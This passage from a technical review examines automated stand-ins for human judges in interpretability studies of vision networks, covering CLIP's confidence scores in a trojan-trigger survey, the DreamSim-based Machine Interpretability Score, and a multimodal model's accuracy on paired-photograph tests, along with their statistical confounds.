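This is the ratio rule with exp(c·s) as each option's attraction. The confidence depends strongly on c. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 to the right option and 0.23 to each distractor. With c = 100, a usual value for CLIP, the confidence in the right option is 51%. With c = 50, the same image and options give 28%.

CLIP's average confidence is also a different quantity from the share of people who choose an option. Each person saw ten images in a row and gave one answer. For the seven methods that don't depict inner neurons, CLIP's score is its confidence in the right option for each image separately, averaged over the ten. Two invented cases show how far apart the two measures can be:

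- For every image, CLIP's confidence is 30% for the fork and 10% for each distractor. Its score is 30%, although the fork is its first choice every time. If 100 people all found the fork slightly more likely than anything else, their score would be 100%.
- One image shows a clear fork, for which CLIP's confidence is 95%, and the other nine are useless and get 5% each. CLIP's average is 14%, barely above chance. People need only the one good image, so nearly all of them might choose the fork.

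For the two methods that depict inner neurons, Casper and colleagues used only the image that CLIP "classified with the highest confidence" instead of averaging over all ten, because each image shows a different neuron. The quoted phrase could mean two things. If it means the image with the highest confidence in the right option, the rule greatly favours these methods. Suppose all ten images are useless, and for each one CLIP's confidence is 65% for an option picked at random and 5% for each of the others. The average confidence in the right option is then 12.5%, the chance level. But there is a 74% chance that CLIP favours the right option for at least one of the ten images, so the best image scores 49% on average.

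If the phrase means the image with the highest confidence in any option, the expected score stays at 12.5%, but each question depends on a single image, so the scores vary much more. Under either reading, CLIP's scores for inner neurons aren't comparable with its scores for the other methods.

Casper and colleagues report that people did better than CLIP and were more consistent, and they recommend human trials until automatic ones improve. They give a single description of how the methods compared, which covers both people's and CLIP's answers. The CPPN images of the output neuron, the two RFLA methods and SNAFUE did best on average, TABOR and the Fourier images did worst, and no method worked for the style triggers. CLIP therefore seems to have agreed with people about which methods were better, though it favored the right answers less strongly.

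They don't report how closely CLIP's scores followed people's from one trigger to the next, which matters more for a stand-in than average accuracy. For instance, people shown TABOR's noise chose the strawberry nearly half the time, so a good stand-in would have to choose it about as often.

Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the description of images, using the captioning model BLIP to describe each of ten images found by SNAFUE and ChatGPT to summarize what the captions had in common. This worked for images of cats and of children. For black and white objects and for red cars, the summaries named the objects but missed some of the qualities they shared, and for images with stripes or bars ChatGPT found no common theme. Captions tend to name objects, so they can easily omit a colour or texture that ten different objects share. They judged people clearly better at this task too,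 though both models date from 2022.

### A similarity measure takes the two-image test

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel takes the participant's place in the task that uses two query photographs. It relies on DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), DreamSim joins the vectors from three models (CLIP, its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, and DINO) and adjusts them to match people's judgments of similarity.

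Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. The right answer is q⁺ and the wrong one is q⁻. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between a query image and a set of references, the calculation is

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αD))

The first bracket measures how much better the right answer fits the strong references than the weak ones, and the second does the same for the wrong answer. The probability of a correct choice is p, and a unit's MIS is p averaged over 20 questions with different query images. The constant α adjusts the scores to the range of human scores, and the researchers set it using 5% of the units that people had already tested.

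They give α as 0.16, which can't be right if α multiplies D as in the published formula. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so D can't exceed 4 and the formula would limit p to 65%, yet some units score 99%. The program presumably divides D by 0.16 instead, which gives a p of 87% when D = 0.3.

The MIS agrees closely with people. Its correlation with human scores across individual units is 0.80, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82, because only about 30 people answered for each unit. Across networks, the correlation is 0.98, but that figure is less informative than it looks. It comes from 14 points, because the human study tested two of the nine networks in several settings. All nine networks scored roughly 80% on the standard task, so if the points include the harder query images, which lowered people's scores sharply, a few low points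 may account for much of the correlation.

A better test is whether the MIS predicts answers people have not yet given. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel calculated it for untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network, and then recruited 236 people. The high groups had an average MIS of 99% in both networks, and the low groups had 63% and 59%. People's scores were close to these predictions, and randomly chosen units scored between the two groups. The correlation was 0.85, though choosing only extreme units tends to raise a correlation.

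An earlier attempt shows that the choice of similarity measure matters. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt and colleagues used an older measure, LPIPS, which matched people's answers for the early layers of a ResNet-50 but was less accurate for later layers, where units tend to respond to more complex things.

### What the machine's success suggests about the task

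DreamSim compares whole pictures and has no information about the unit. If it can predict people's scores almost as well as the data allow, people may also be relying largely on the overall resemblance between scenes. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a unit whose photographs all look alike is easy both for someone who matches scenes and for someone who works out the feature. Questions where the scene and the feature suggest different answers would distinguish the two strategies.

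The formula also has the elimination problem. Suppose the strong references don't help, because both query images have a similarity of 0.3 to them. The weak references and the wrong answer all show corn and have a similarity of 0.6, while the right answer has a similarity of 0.3 to the weak references. D is then (0.3 − 0.3) − (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.3, and p is 87%, as high as for many units that people understand. Human scores have the same flaw, so a close match with them can't reveal it. Researchers could easily measure it with a machine by replacing the strong references with mid-ranked photographs for every unit and recalculating the score. Colin and colleagues needed 108 participants to do this for two networks.

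Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores per network ranged from about 80% to 91%, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The human study covered only nine networks, far too few to establish such a trend.

In an exploratory test, they found no systematic difference between a network's original units and directions learned by sparse autoencoders. In the human studies, by contrast, people rated learned directions higher than single neurons or understood them better. The networks and methods differ, so the results may not conflict, but it would be useful to check the MIS against new human answers for this comparison.

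Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance. Many of its units seem to respond to colour, judging by the photographs that activate them, and people could presumably match colours too. The score may therefore predict fairly well what people would do, but it can't show that a unit has learned anything. After one pass through the training data, the average score rose to about 93%, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple colour and shape detectors form first and are later replaced by more complex features.

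In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested several other automatic scores by comparing trained sparse autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. A score called MonoSemanticity, which also depends on how similar a unit's activating images are, differed little among the three. Another score was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

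Their own scores passed the test. One compares the photographs that activate a direction, or a small group of directions, with labels people had already given them, such as a bird's colours and patterns. The other measures whether the matching directions respond when a single attribute differs between two pictures, such as a plain or a spotted breast. This reuses human work instead of imitating it, but a direction that stands for something nobody labelled can't get credit.

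Most of the MIS's validation used natural photographs as references, which also limits its use for judging visualizations. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report similar results for another type of explanation, but note that each type may need its own settings. If researchers adjust α separately for photographs and visualizations, a difference between the two scores could partly reflect the adjustment.

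### A language model takes the two-image test

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, could predict which of two photographs activates a learned direction more. The directions came from two vision networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and were tested on ImageNet and three specialized image collections, two of birds and one of cars. Each of the eight combinations of network and collection had 1,000 directions, with five pairs of photographs per direction.

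The two photographs in a pair had to be very similar overall in the network's representation, but one had to activate the direction at most 15% as strongly as the other. As with hard distractors, this makes it hard to choose correctly from general resemblance.

The study's main purpose was to test a new kind of visualization. Gu and colleagues take a photograph's representation inside the network, weaken or strengthen one direction, and use a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. Strengthening a direction that stands for white tail feathers, for example, should make the bird's tail whiter. The table gives GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy with each type of explanation. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the first column of results averages the six combinations for birds and cars.

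| Explanation | Birds and cars | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written from strongly activating photographs | 60.6% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 64.6% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 66.1% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 70.6% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 72.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

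Weakly activating photographs helped far more than reconstructions, adding six points for birds and cars compared with about 1.5. Gu and colleagues take this to mean that contrast is informative. But some of the six points may come from process of elimination. The close match between the two query photographs should limit this effect, but only a control with mid-ranked photographs would show by how much.

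Reconstructions improved the score in seven of eight combinations when the model also saw both kinds of photograph, but the gain was small compared with other variation in the study. In two smaller tests with 200 directions from one of the bird collections, apparently under the same condition, the score with strongly activating photographs alone was 70.6% in one and 63.4% in the other. The reconstructions are also imprecise. When the researchers ran them back through the network, the direction's response changed as intended only 64% of the time.

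Gu and colleagues report no human participants, so the table doesn't show whether people would reach 72%, or whether reconstructions would help people more or less than they helped the model. Seeing a tail turn white might help a person who isn't a birdwatcher a lot, but might be unnecessary for a model that can already identify hundreds of species.

The study also did not test performance without an explanation. The researchers excluded directions that respond mainly to the background, so choosing the photograph with the larger or clearer bird might work better than chance even without an explanation. This matters most for the text explanations, which scored only about ten points above 50% for birds and cars.

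They did compare their results with a CLIP score, which measures how closely a description matches the pictures it should describe. For four types of evidence, the CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204, while GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy with descriptions written from the same four types ranged from 63% to 67%. They conclude that CLIP is too coarse for details such as the markings on a bird. The same problem could affect any study that scores people's descriptions by CLIP similarity, as Colin and colleagues did, although their photographs were more varied.

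How well a language model can replace human participants also depends on the question. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Xu, Lan and Lu asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to predict a neuron's response to each small region of an image. It failed because it couldn't locate the regions well enough, so they used an image segmentation program instead. Choosing between two whole photographs doesn't require locating regions.

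### Invisible patterns and shared models

A machine may answer correctly because of details that people can't see. In the last of the Bristol experiments, at least nine out of ten networks confidently gave each fooling image the same label, but people scored below chance when the distractors were hard. Scores from one of those networks would have made the images look perfectly legible. In the trojan survey, CLIP did worse than people, so invisible patterns can't have helped it much overall, though they may have raised individual scores. CLIP labelled VITAL's images about as accurately as real photographs, but those labels may also have depended on details that people can't see.

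One check would be to blur the images slightly or add faint noise before giving them to the machine. Changes that small hardly affect people's answers, so a machine whose answers shift a lot is probably using fine detail that people ignore.

Another problem arises when the judge shares a model with the method it scores. None of the nine methods in the trojan survey used CLIP, but two of the competition entries, FEUD and TextCAVs, did. This did no harm in the competition because its judges were people. A CLIP judge could have recognized a fork in one of FEUD's unfinished patches, as FEUD's CLIP-based captioning program did and for the same reason, even if no person could see it. An answer key reduces this problem because CLIP gets no credit for recognizing the wrong object. Without a key, a mistake shared by the method and the judge can be scored as a success.

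DreamSim contains CLIP, and the MIS ranks networks trained by CLIP's method. DreamSim may score photographs that activate a unit of such a network as more similar than people would. Two of the nine networks in the human study were CLIP networks, so the public data allow a direct check. If the MIS exceeds human scores by more for those two than for the other seven, DreamSim's use of CLIP is probably responsible.

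Overlap between the model that answers and the model used to choose the images can also lower a score. Gu and colleagues chose pairs of photographs that DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 represents as similar. DreamSim includes an earlier DINO model, so it would probably score poorly on the DINOv3 pairs even where people could easily tell the photographs apart.

In the same study, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the text explanations and then used them to answer. It may answer more accurately from its own phrasing than a person would, which would raise the scores for text. Text still scored lower than the photographs it was based on in all eight combinations, so any such advantage was too small to reverse that order. Having a different model answer from the same explanations would measure the advantage.

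Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope it will become possible to train networks to score well on the MIS, which would be a harder test of the measure than any of these. Its agreement with people was measured on networks that had not been trained to maximize it. A network rewarded for a high MIS could develop units whose photographs DreamSim rates as similar but people do not, much as an image optimized without constraints can get a high score from a classifier and still look like static. Researchers would need to survey people again to find out whether the trained network's units had actually become easier to understand.
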